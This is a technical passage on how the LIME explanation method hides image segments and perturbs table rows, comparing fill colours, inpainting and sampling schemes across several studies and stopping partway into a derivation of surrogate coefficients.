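Since each segment is visible in half the samples, this equals the average prediction with the segment visible minus the average prediction with it hidden. The fill affects both averages, because about half of the other segments are hidden in these samples. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important segment can score near zero if the fill resembles it. One of their test models returns 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold. If a segment's mean colour is above the threshold, painting the segment in that colour doesn't change the output, so the segment scores near zero even though the model checks its pixels.

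Deep networks are not linear, but the formula still partly matches LIME on them. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each weight $\lambda_u$ with the network's average sensitivity to that pixel as the photograph fades into its filled version. For Inception v3, a large image network, the formula's top five segments and LIME's top five had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.35, or two to three shared segments. Random choices would give about 0.05. For a network with one hidden layer, the overlap was 0.99.

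### Eleven ways to colour a hidden segment

Sokol and Flach measured how strongly different fills change the predictions of Inception v3. They scaled square photographs from ImageNet to 256 × 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide each into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments. Then they hid a growing number of segments, from none to all, with 100 random patterns at each step. For each pattern, they recorded the squared change in the probability of the class that Inception v3 had ranked first for the intact photograph.

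The comparison covered eleven strategies for colouring hidden segments. Six used a fixed colour (black, white, red, green, blue or pink), and one used each segment's mean colour. The other four used random colours. They drew either one colour for all hidden segments or a separate one for each, and either kept the same colours for every pattern of hidden segments in an image or drew new ones for each pattern.

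Ten of the eleven replacement strategies gave nearly the same results. Filling each hidden segment with its own mean colour changed the predictions much less, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40. This is because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a small segment already looks much like its mean. When every segment is filled this way, a photograph becomes a mosaic that a person can often still recognise. If each segment were a single pixel, the photograph would not change at all. Even large segments change little if they cover a blurred background, as in portraits.

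The replacement colour can greatly change the predicted probability. Inception v3 gave one photograph an 84% probability of showing an "Eskimo dog". Sokol and Flach divided the photograph into 11 segments and hid all but one. The probability was still 78% when mean colours replaced the hidden segments and 56% when each got a different random colour, but only 15% when they were black. Random colours leave the borders between segments visible, and SLIC tends to place these borders along the outline of the dog.

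Sokol and Flach conclude that analysts should avoid the mean colour, although it is the default in the LIME package. Their results don't show that the other ten fills are interchangeable in an explanation. Suppose hiding segment A in black lowers a probability by 0.5 and hiding segment B in black lowers it by 0.1, but with white, the two effects are swapped. Both colours have an average effect of 0.3, but they rank the segments in opposite orders. An average over random patterns and many images cannot reveal this difference.

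### The snow behind the wolf

The mean colour also matters in one of the best-known uses of LIME, explaining a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made the classifier flawed by training it on photographs with snow behind every wolf and none of the huskies. They then tested whether people would notice the flaw after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. Sokol and Flach doubt that these explanations are sound, because the mean colour of a snowy segment is off-white and the segment still looks like snow after LIME "hides" it. The prediction would then barely change, so LIME could not measure what the snow contributes. Sokol and Flach base this on their own experiments and did not rerun the wolf classifier.

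The argument works better against a result that shows no reliance on snow. A mean fill pushes the score of uniform snow towards zero, as in the table above, so LIME would miss a reliance on snow. There is no reason to expect a mean fill to make LIME report a reliance that does not exist, and the choice of training photographs made a real reliance on snow very likely here.

It is also unclear whether that example used the mean fill. The 2016 paper describes a hidden segment as "grayed out", which could mean one fixed grey for the whole image. With a mid-grey fill, the invented snow segment scores 0.18 instead of 0. Sokol and Flach's doubt matters most when LIME, run with its default fill, indicates that a plain background such as sky, water or a studio wall plays no part in a prediction.

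### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

Filling a segment with a solid colour hides its content, but also adds something that was not in the photograph. The analyst cannot simply leave a hole when the model is a convolutional network, because it slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how a solid fill affects one such network, a ResNet-50. They blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the new predictions.

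When half of the squares were black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph of a flatworm was classified as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These answers are understandable, since a grid of black squares looks like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning errors caused by how an analyst marks a region as missing rather than by the loss of its content.

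The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were only distantly related to the original class, as measured by their distance in WordNet, a dictionary that groups related concepts. The same bias appeared in other convolutional networks, including Inception v3. It also appeared when the fill was the dataset's average colour or random colours, and when SLIC segments were used instead of squares. The bias was weaker for very large squares, so it may have had less effect on Sokol and Flach's coarser segmentations.

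Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, including five that Sokol and Flach used (black, white, red, green and blue). They compared the top-ranked squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random rankings would. Fills with similar average effects can therefore produce very different explanations.

Some of this disagreement may have come from sampling. A 224 × 224 image has 196 squares of this size, and each explanation used 1,000 samples, so two runs with the same colour would probably also have differed. Measuring how much same-colour runs differ would show how much of the disagreement is due to colour.

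Jain and colleagues also blacked out the top-ranked squares according to four rankings: LIME's ranking for the ResNet-50, one for another ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one for a different kind of network, and a random ranking. The ResNet-50's predictions changed about equally fast with all four. Either LIME's ranking was no better than chance, or black squares disrupted the predictions so much wherever they were placed that the test could not detect a good ranking.

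### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, so a hidden region doesn't need a replacement colour. The model cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a token that includes its position, and processes the tokens as a set. To hide a region, the analyst removes its tokens after the model has added the positions, so the other tokens keep theirs.

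In Jain and colleagues' tests, a small vision transformer often kept its original prediction when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, it usually moved to a related class, such as from "flatworm" to "sea slug". LIME's explanation of this network did best in the top-ranked squares test, and the random ranking did poorly. The explanations agreed perfectly across fill colours, but only because the method uses no fill colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were correct.

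The vision transformer already coped much better than ResNet-50 when both received images with black squares, and dropping the tokens improved its results further. Training can have a similar effect on a convolutional network. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares blacked out, its predictions became much more stable and LIME's explanation of it beat the random one. The vision transformer behaved almost the same with and without such training.

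Dropping tokens requires access to the network's internals, so it isn't possible with a model that only accepts finished images. Each token also represents a whole patch, so when a segment's border cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire patch and remove slightly more than the segment.

### Was the information removed, or was the network misled?

Replacing segments with black lowers the probability of "Eskimo dog" from 84% to 15%. This may be because the black hides the dog well, which is how Sokol and Flach interpret large drops. But Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the black shapes may also push the network towards another class. The squared error is large in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

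The 78% with mean colours is just as ambiguous, because the dog may still be recognisable in the coloured patches, or the one visible segment may show enough of it. Replacing that segment with its mean colour too would help separate these explanations, since any information about the dog would then have to come from the coloured patches.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give evidence that grey fills mislead networks. In their example, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a freight car with a probability of 0.83. The probability fell to 0.39 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey segments were scattered over the background with the car still in view.

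Across 1,000 photographs, a grey square entirely outside the object changed the probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a second network painted a plausible background there instead. Agarwal and Nguyen also collected 100,000 grey LIME samples from 200 photographs and found that 20.5% of them received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. If the predictions had been spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these three labels would have received 0.3%.

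In a similar test, Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs, left other labelled objects visible, and checked whether networks still predicted the same other objects. ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the vision transformer's. Some of the change may reflect what the networks had learned, though, since a chair may be less likely to appear in a photograph without a person.

A cleaner experiment needs a network whose relevant region is known. An analyst could print a small symbol on each training photograph, let the symbol alone determine which of ten equally common labels is correct, and train a network until it ignores everything else. The analyst would then cover either the symbol or an equal area elsewhere. The results might look like this, with invented numbers and a starting probability of 0.95:

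| Fill | Probability with the symbol covered | Probability with an equal area elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Mean colour | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ideal fill | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Here black hides the symbol completely, but it also lowers the probability by 0.40 when it covers a segment without the symbol. Filling such a segment with the mean colour barely changes the probability, but the same fill leaves the symbol largely readable. Neither Sokol and Flach nor Jain and colleagues ran this experiment, which would measure the two effects separately. The results might not carry over to networks trained on ordinary photographs, since a network that has learned to ignore everything except a symbol may also be unusually good at ignoring black patches.

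A check that takes less work, and can be used with any classifier, is to look at which labels gain the lost probability. If the 69 percentage points that "Eskimo dog" lost went to similar breeds, the network was probably still using the visible parts of the dog, whereas a gain for "crossword puzzle" would mean that it was responding to the fill. Sokol and Flach recorded only the probability of the original class.

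### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly recognised a brain tumour in an intact scan. When they blacked out other parts of the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the black patches avoided the central area, where tumours are most likely.

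They measure the shift by comparing how often the model predicts each class for intact images and for masked ones:

$$D = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for masked images. If a model predicts "tumour" for 50% of intact scans but only 20% of masked ones, $D$ is about 0.19. $D$ is 0 when the shares are equal. This measure also mixes the two effects. Random patches sometimes cover the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer, but the change in prediction still adds to $D$ as if it were bias.

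Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its raw class scores (the numbers it converts to probabilities). They fit the correction so that a masked image receives the class the model predicted for the intact one. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the shift more than retraining the model or changing its architecture did. For the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model also did better in a test of whether the top-ranked regions alone preserve the prediction.

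The correction's target is "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, which is questionable. The correction also adds no new information if LIME explains the raw class scores. LIME's explanation is linear in the model, so a single correction only mixes each segment's existing scores for the different classes in fixed proportions. If LIME explains probabilities instead, the correction can do more, for instance by raising predictions that were so close to zero that hiding another segment made no visible difference.

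### Blur and noise

Blurring a segment avoids hard edges and artificial colours, but it may not hide enough. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Jain and colleagues found that blur reduced missingness bias but did not eliminate it, and they could still roughly make out what the fully blurred photographs showed.

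Agarwal and Nguyen compared several fills by covering only the bird in each of 1,000 photographs. Inception v3 classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 26.4% when the fill was blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with a generated background and 4.4% with random noise. They take the low accuracy with generated backgrounds as evidence that these remove the bird more effectively than blur or grey. By that standard, noise would be the best fill, although it looks nothing like a natural photograph. A network may also recognise some species from the water or branches around the bird, so its accuracy might stay above zero even if a fill removed the bird completely.

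### Painting in a plausible background

The generated backgrounds came from an inpainter, a network trained to fill gaps in photographs so that the result looks natural. Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainter called DeepFill to LIME and named the combination LIME-G. It runs each sample through the inpainter before passing it to the classifier, and otherwise works the same way as LIME.

LIME-G had a better deletion score than LIME with a grey fill, both on 2,000 ImageNet photographs (0.117 against 0.136, where lower is better) and on photographs of places (0.158 against 0.192). The deletion test zeroes the top-ranked pixels and does not use the inpainter, so this result is more convincing than the circular comparisons of BERT replacements with word deletion. On another measure, which crops the photograph to its most influential region and checks whether the classifier still recognises it, LIME-G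 and LIME did about equally well.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa, in a version of LIME called LILI. Part of the motivation was a photograph of a band-aid. None of eight colour fills, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring segments, gave the band-aid the highest score, but LILI did.

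They explained Inception v3's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs with each method. LIME used its default mean colour.

| Measure | Better when | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs | Lower | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Crop score, no extra margin | Lower | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Crop score, best margin | Lower | – | −1.744 | −1.816 |
| Agreement between runs | Higher | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
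| Seconds per explanation | Lower | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The first row gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the values inside Inception v3 for 10,000 real photographs with those for 50,000 perturbed ones. By this measure, LILI's images were by far the most realistic, while DeepFill's were less realistic than those filled with plain mean colours. A realistic image can still contain the content that was meant to be hidden. If an inpainter restored every hidden segment perfectly, its distance would be near zero, but explanations based on its images would be useless.

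The crop score combines the area of the cropped region with the classifier's confidence in it. LILI's best average is 0.19 lower than LIME's, equivalent to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence. This difference is modest, given that the middle half of LILI's scores spans more than one point. LILI's best average also comes from the best of four margins tested on the same 100 photographs. With the widest margin, LILI (−1.692) did worse than LIME-G (−1.744).

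Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME-G's explanations varied less between random samples than LIME's, whereas Lindl and colleagues found that they varied more. This may be because the two studies used different fills for ordinary LIME. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey, which often drives predictions close to zero and leaves little signal for the surrogate to fit. Lindl and colleagues used mean colours, which keep most photographs recognisable. An inpainter also adds variation, because what it paints into a segment depends on which other segments are hidden.

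### The inpainter's own assumptions

An inpainter may put back what the analyst wants to remove. In one of Lindl and colleagues' examples, the mask covered three rose hips but left thin traces of their edges, and LaMa used those traces to paint the rose hips back in. Extending the mask by eight pixels on every side hid the traces. LaMa then painted background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

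The wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring segments that should stay visible. Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 segments per photograph in images 299 pixels wide, using LIME's default segmentation. A square segment of average size would be about 39 pixels across. A margin of eight pixels would double the hidden area, and a margin of three would add a third. Part of a segment's score may therefore come from hiding its neighbours' pixels.

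The inpainter's output also depends on which parts of the image remain visible. When Agarwal and Nguyen hid only the background of bird photographs, DeepFill filled it with feathers and beaks. Similar cases can occur in LIME's random samples when most of the visible segments belong to the object.

The replacement also depends on the inpainter's training data. The LaMa model that Lindl and colleagues describe learned from photographs of places and celebrities' faces, which are of little use for filling a gap in a brain scan. An inpainter trained only on healthy scans would replace a tumour with healthy tissue, while one trained on patients' scans might paint a tumour back in. The same region would then get a high score with the first inpainter and a low one with the second, even with the same classifier.

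Inpainting does not solve the problem with the snow behind the wolf either. If the analyst hides one segment of snow, a good inpainter will use the surrounding snow to fill the gap with more snow, and the score will be close to zero, as it is with the mean colour. As with "hot" in "hot air balloons", a score near zero does not show whether the classifier responds to what the analyst hid.

To find that out, the analyst has to choose the replacement deliberately, for example by putting grass where all the snow was. Sokol and Flach suggest covering a segment with another object or retouching it to match its surroundings, but they note that both are hard to automate unless each segment is a complete object. Lindl and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Aghakishiyeva and colleagues that outlines objects in drone photographs with Segment Anything and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to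 remove or replace either the objects or the background. Generating images this way takes much more computation than LaMa, which makes it impractical for the 1,000 samples of a typical LIME explanation. But comparing snow with grass needs only one generated image, and it shows how much the probability of "wolf" changes when the same animal stands on grass.

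## How a table row is moved from one hyper-rectangle to another

Sokol and Flach point out that table columns, unlike single pixels, often make sense to people already, so an explanation does not always need new units. On/off units become useful when someone asks how much one characteristic of a row, such as a high sugar content, contributes to the prediction.

### From exact values to intervals

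The simplest unit would be the exact value. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. The unit would be on for foods with exactly 70 g and off for all others. This works for a category, such as whether a food contains nuts, but makes little sense for a number, because 69 g would count as the absence of 70 g just as much as 0 g or 100 g would. Randomly drawn values would also almost never be exactly 70 g, so the unit would be off in nearly every perturbed row.

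Intervals are closer to how people think about quantities. If the analyst cuts the feature at 40 and 80, as Sokol and Flach do, there are three intervals: below 40, from 40 up to 80, and 80 or more. The explained value of 70 lies in the middle one, so the unit is now "between 40 and 80". For any other row $x'$, the on/off vector has the entries

$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x'_i \text{ and } x_i \text{ share an interval or category} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

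Suppose that the table also has a column for fat, which the analyst cuts at 20 g and 40 g, and that the explained food contains 25 g. The two sets of intervals divide the data space into nine hyper-rectangles, or cells, and the explained food lies in the central one. Each cell has a vector (sugar, fat):

| | Sugar below 40 g | Sugar 40 g to under 80 g | Sugar 80 g or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat 40 g or more | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
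| Fat 20 g to under 40 g | 0, 1 | **1, 1** | 0, 1 |
| Fat below 20 g | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Switching off sugar makes the food jump sideways into another column of this grid. Switching off fat makes it jump up or down.

### The return journey

The vector (0, 1) does not contain enough information to query the model. To turn it back into a food, the software picks one of the two other sugar intervals at random, then draws a value inside it, perhaps 12 g or 93 g. It also needs a fat value from the known fat interval.

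Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how LIME does this by default when all features are numerical:

1. Cut each feature into $p$ intervals that each hold the same share of the training rows. The default is four.
2. Record the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each interval.
3. Find the interval that contains the explained row's value for each feature.
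4. To create a new row, choose one of the $p$ intervals for each feature, all with equal probability.
5. Draw a value inside each chosen interval.
6. Write 1 for each feature whose chosen interval is the explained row's, and 0 for the others.
7. Query the model, and repeat steps 4 to 6 until there are enough rows (5,000 by default) to fit the surrogate.

The draw in step 5 comes from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at the ends of the interval. For an interval from $a$ to $b$, its density is

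$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{e^{-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}, \qquad a \le t \le b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation from step 2, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. The denominator rescales the curve so that the probabilities inside the interval add up to 1. An error trace on Lightrun, a troubleshooting site, shows an older version of the LIME package making the same kind of draw, with the interval's own mean and standard deviation.

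Garreau and von Luxburg warn that this curve fits some data badly, especially in finance, where extreme values are common. Suppose the top interval for income runs from 60,000 to 5 million, with a mean of 120,000 and a standard deviation of 200,000. Half of the draws would then exceed about 220,000, but with that mean, at most 38% of the real incomes in the interval can be that high.

Sokol and Flach start from a vector of ones and zeros and look for a row that fits it, whereas LIME chooses the intervals first and derives the vector from them. With four equally likely intervals, a feature is therefore switched on in only a quarter of the samples. In a table with ten features, an average sample has 7.5 switched off, and only about two of the 5,000 samples have two or fewer off. By comparison, for a text of ten distinct words, LIME removes just one or two words in about 1,000 of 5,000 samples.

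### What the package's code does

The source code of the package's table module, *lime tabular*, mostly follows these steps. In step 4, however, it chooses each interval with probability proportional to the number of training rows it contains, not with equal probability. With quartiles, the two rules give nearly the same probabilities unless many rows share one value. For example, if 60% of people have no investment income, those rows must all go into the same interval.

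A row's weight depends only on how many of its features are switched off. The width of the weighting function is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features in LIME's code and documentation, but Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$. With the first width, a row with every feature switched off still has 41% of the weight of the explained row (51% with the second). Because most samples are far from the explained row and the weights barely correct for this, LIME's explanations of tables are much less local than the method's name suggests.

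In a table, a unit that is on still gets a new value. The code replaces 70 g of sugar with another draw from the same interval, such as 52 g, whereas a word that is on in a text stays the same. Only the first of the 5,000 samples is the row being explained. LIME in effect explains the hyper-rectangle, and Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that any two rows in the same hyper-rectangle get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

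In the *lime tabular* code, the `sample_around_instance` option has no effect when features are cut into intervals, which is the default. Users may choose this option to get a more local explanation because, according to LIME's documentation, it centres the draws on the explained row. The documentation doesn't mention the exception.

### One vector, many rows

Converting a row to its vector loses information twice. First, the intervals merge different values, so 41 g and 79 g of sugar become the same. Then the vector merges all the other intervals into "absent", so 10 g and 95 g become the same. The first loss is necessary to have units that people can understand. The second is harder to justify because it combines foods that nobody would describe with the same word.

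The second loss grows quickly with the number of features. With $p$ intervals per feature, a vector with $k$ zeros covers $(p-1)^k$ cells. Ten features with four intervals each produce 1,048,576 cells but only 1,024 vectors, and the all-zeros vector covers 59,049 of those cells. Sokol and Flach illustrate this loss with a small invented dataset of red and green points. The intervals separate the two colours well, but when one particular row is explained, a red cell and two green cells get the same vector.

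Two similar rows can also get very different explanations if their values fall into different intervals, as with foods containing 79 g and 81 g of sugar, even if the model gives them almost the same score. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may account for some of the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in LIME's explanations in 2018.

Because many table rows share the same vector, the software has to choose randomly when it turns a vector back into a row. A text or an image with a fixed fill can be rebuilt without random choice from the stored words or pixels. The software can store each table row it generates with its vector and look the row up later, but Sokol and Flach note that this does not help when it has only a vector to start from.

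The random draw makes the leave-one-out score noisy. Suppose a model scores how healthy a food is, and gives 0.9 to foods with less than 40 g of sugar, 0.5 to those in the middle interval and 0.1 to those with 80 g or more. If the analyst switches off sugar for a food in the middle interval with a single draw, the score is either −0.4 or 0.4, depending on which of the other two intervals is drawn. Averaging over 100 draws still leaves a typical error of 0.04, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600 draws. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree but does not make the score more accurate.

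### A feature that matters but scores zero

If both outer intervals are equally likely, the model's average answer with sugar switched off approaches (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 as the number of draws grows. Its answer inside the explained interval is also 0.5, so the score for sugar approaches 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This makes sugar look irrelevant, although it is the only feature the model uses.

A fitted surrogate has the same problem. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, with a very wide weighting function LIME's coefficient for a feature approaches

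$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

which, as for image segments, equals the average answer with the unit on minus the average with it off. In the example, both expectations are 0.5. The model's answers range from 0.1 to 0.9, but the surrogate predicts 0.5 for every food and its R² is zero, which should at least warn the analyst that something is missing.

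The score correctly measures how the middle interval compares, on average, with the others, but it can mislead a reader who takes it to show whether the model uses sugar. For a food with 20 g, the score would be 0.9 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.6. Someone who compared the two explanations might conclude that the model uses sugar for one food but not for the other.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with LIME. They took a linear model with ten features, whose training values were spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained the same row using either four or five intervals per feature. LIME's coefficients were clearly different from zero with four intervals, but with five, all ten were close to zero, in theory and in 100 repeated runs.

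If a feature is split into five intervals, their averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The central interval's average of 0 equals the average of the other four, so a row in that interval gets a coefficient of zero however heavily the model weights the feature. Four intervals have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and none is central. A value just above zero falls in the interval with average 2.5. The other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the feature's weight in the model.

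Reporting each jump separately avoids this cancellation. In the sugar example, moving the food to the lower interval raises its health score from 0.5 to 0.9, and moving it to the upper one lowers the score to 0.1. The two comparisons therefore give scores of −0.4 and 0.4. Sokol and Flach similarly recommend narrowing the foil to a clearly bounded range instead of using everything outside the explained interval.

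### Foods that cannot exist

LIME draws each feature separately, so the perturbed rows lose any relationship the features had in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg emphasise. In the food table, LIME might draw 93 g of sugar and 45 g of fat for the same row, a total of 138 g in 100 g of food. Such a food is off-distribution, like the pregnant men among the invented patient records.

Even a row with both units on can be impossible. The explained food contains 70 g of sugar and 25 g of fat, but its cell extends to nearly 80 g of sugar and 40 g of fat. If the draws were spread evenly over this cell, a quarter of them would have more than 100 g of sugar and fat combined.

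In their fact-sheet template, Sokol and Flach ask developers to list any assumption of feature independence among an explanation method's caveats. This helps analysts choose between methods, but not decide whether the assumption is acceptable.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Conditional sampling avoids such foods by drawing only values that occur together with the values that are kept. Its supporters want explanations to be faithful to the data, while those who prefer independent sampling want faithfulness to the model.

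Suppose a table has two columns, sugar and carbohydrates, and a model gives a food 0.9 for "unhealthy" if its sugar content is high and 0.1 if it is low, ignoring carbohydrates. In the training data, half of the foods are high in both, and the other half are low in both. The food whose prediction is being explained is high in both. Here, a missing value can be drawn from anywhere in its column, including its original interval, as is usual for Shapley values.

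| Columns that stay | Average answer, independent draws | Average answer, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sugar only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Carbohydrates only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With independent draws, the Shapley values are 0.4 for sugar and 0 for carbohydrates, which matches how the model works. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a similar property for LIME, whose coefficients for unused features are zero apart from sampling noise. With conditional draws, each column gets 0.2, because knowing that a food is high in carbohydrates is enough to predict the model's answer. The leave-one-out score for sugar is zero with conditional draws, because what is missing can be inferred from the remaining column. "Hot" scored almost zero in "hot air balloons" for the same reason.

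Defenders of conditional sampling can reply that independent draws only appear faithful to the model. Half of the foods behind the 0.5 in the third row combine low sugar with high carbohydrates, which never happens in this data. This model ignores carbohydrates, so its predictions for such foods are still sensible, but a more complicated model might give arbitrary ones. An explanation would then describe the model's behaviour on foods it will never be used on. A dishonest developer could also build a model that detects impossible rows and gives harmless predictions for them, so that an audit would find nothing wrong.

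Which argument is stronger depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' job titles but not their sex, and the two are correlated. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the sex column needs independent sampling, because conditional sampling could give that column a score even though the model never uses it. If the auditor wants to know whether decisions differ between men and women, the conditional score is relevant, but comparing approval rates would answer the question more directly.

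Conditional sampling is also difficult. If ten features are unrelated and each has four equally full intervals, a training set of 10,000 rows contains about ten that match the explained row on five given features. For eight features, the expected number is 0.15. The analyst then has to estimate the missing values with a second model, whose errors become part of the explanation. Jumps make the problem worse because they force a value to leave its interval. In the example, no food is low in sugar and high in carbohydrates, so there are no rows to sample from when sugar must jump and carbohydrates must stay.

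An easier compromise is to draw features independently and discard rows that break a known rule, such as those where sugar and fat add up to more than 100 g. This removes the most absurd queries but reintroduces some dependence between features. Sugar is a carbohydrate, so a sensible rule would discard any food with more sugar than carbohydrates. Fixing carbohydrates at a low value would limit how much sugar the remaining foods can contain, and the unused column could again receive a score.

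### Drawing rows before vectors

Sokol and Flach propose starting with complete rows in the original data space, so that binary vectors never have to be converted back into rows. The analyst generates or selects the rows, queries the model with them and then computes their vectors. Computing a vector from a row involves no randomness, so no values have to be guessed. Sokol and Flach expect this to make explanations more stable.

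Reversing the order does not achieve that by itself. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, uses a single normal distribution for each feature and places the interval boundaries at its exact quantiles. In that setting, drawing rows first and drawing intervals first produce the same distribution of samples. The benefit has to come from choosing better rows, such as real training rows, which avoid impossible foods and give the same explanation every time if the set of rows is fixed.

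Sokol and Flach acknowledge that this approach loses the locality and diversity that come from sampling the vectors directly. An analyst who starts from vectors can make sure that many of them have only one or two zeros, whereas real rows seldom resemble the explained one so closely. This is a serious objection to the general proposal, but a weaker one when the alternative is LIME's default code, which rarely produces such vectors either.

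The analyst can restore locality by drawing rows near the one being explained or by giving nearby rows more weight. The simplified LIME in Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper weights nearby rows more, using distances between the actual values instead of the vectors. For a food with 79 g of sugar, a food with 81 g is then close and one with 41 g is far away, although only the 41 g food is in the same interval.

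How far the draws reach also determines what the score means. In the health example, if a share $q$ of the draws outside the explained interval falls below 40 g, the score for sugar is $0.5 - 0.9q - 0.1(1-q) = 0.4 - 0.8q$. The following values of $q$ come from different ways of drawing the sugar content, always between 0 and 100 g:

| How the analyst draws other sugar values | Share of outside draws below 40 g | Score for sugar |
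|---|---|---|
| Normal curve around 70 g, standard deviation 5 g | 0% | 0.40 |
| Normal curve around 70 g, standard deviation 20 g | 22% | 0.23 |
| Equal chance for each outer interval | 50% | 0 |
| Evenly between 0 and 100 g | 67% | −0.13 |
| From training data with three times as many foods below 40 g as above 80 g | 75% | −0.20 |

With the narrowest curve, the food is compared only with slightly sweeter ones, so its 70 g of sugar appears to help its health score. With the training data, it is compared mostly with foods that contain much less sugar, so the same 70 g appears to hurt the score. Most samples from the narrow curve are also wasted, because only about 2% of them leave the explained interval.

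The LIME package can also draw rows directly if the user turns off the intervals. The code in *lime tabular* then draws each numerical feature from a normal curve centred on the training mean or, with `sample_around_instance`, on the feature's value in the row being explained. The current LIME documentation also lists Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over slices of each feature's distribution. With the intervals off, the surrogate's coefficients refer to amounts of sugar instead of an interval such as "between 40 and 80". An analyst who wants directly drawn rows and coefficients for intervals has to draw the rows separately and compute the vectors afterwards.

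## What a linear surrogate's coefficients measure after such jumps

A leave-one-out score compares a row with versions of it in which one value has jumped to another interval. A linear surrogate uses all the sampled rows, including those in which several values have jumped, so each of its coefficients mixes many comparisons. With two features, we can write out the mixture in full.

### Four groups of rows

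Take the food with 70 g of sugar and 25 g of fat again, and a model that estimates the probability that a food is confectionery. Every sampled food belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether its sugar and its fat lie in the same intervals as the explained food's. Let $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ be the number of foods in each group, and $y_{11}$, $y_{10}$, $y_{01}$ and $y_{00}$ the model's average predictions. In this invented example, the averages are:

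| Group | Vector (sugar, fat) | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar and fat match | 1, 1 | 0.9 |
| Only sugar matches | 1, 0 | 0.6 |
| Only fat matches | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither matches | 0, 0 | 0.1 |

A least-squares fit depends only on these averages and the counts. The surrogate's only input is the vector, so it predicts the same value for every food in a group, and the spread of the model's predictions within a group does not affect which coefficients fit best. Sokol and Flach derive the coefficients from these quantities in an appendix, using an argument that first appeared in their *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020). They use ordinary least squares, which weights every row equally.

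### The fit without an intercept

The simplest surrogate is $g(z) = \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2$, where $\beta_1$ is the score for sugar and $\beta_2$ the score for fat. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two conditions. The surrogate's average must equal the model's average over all foods that match on sugar, and also over all foods that match on fat:

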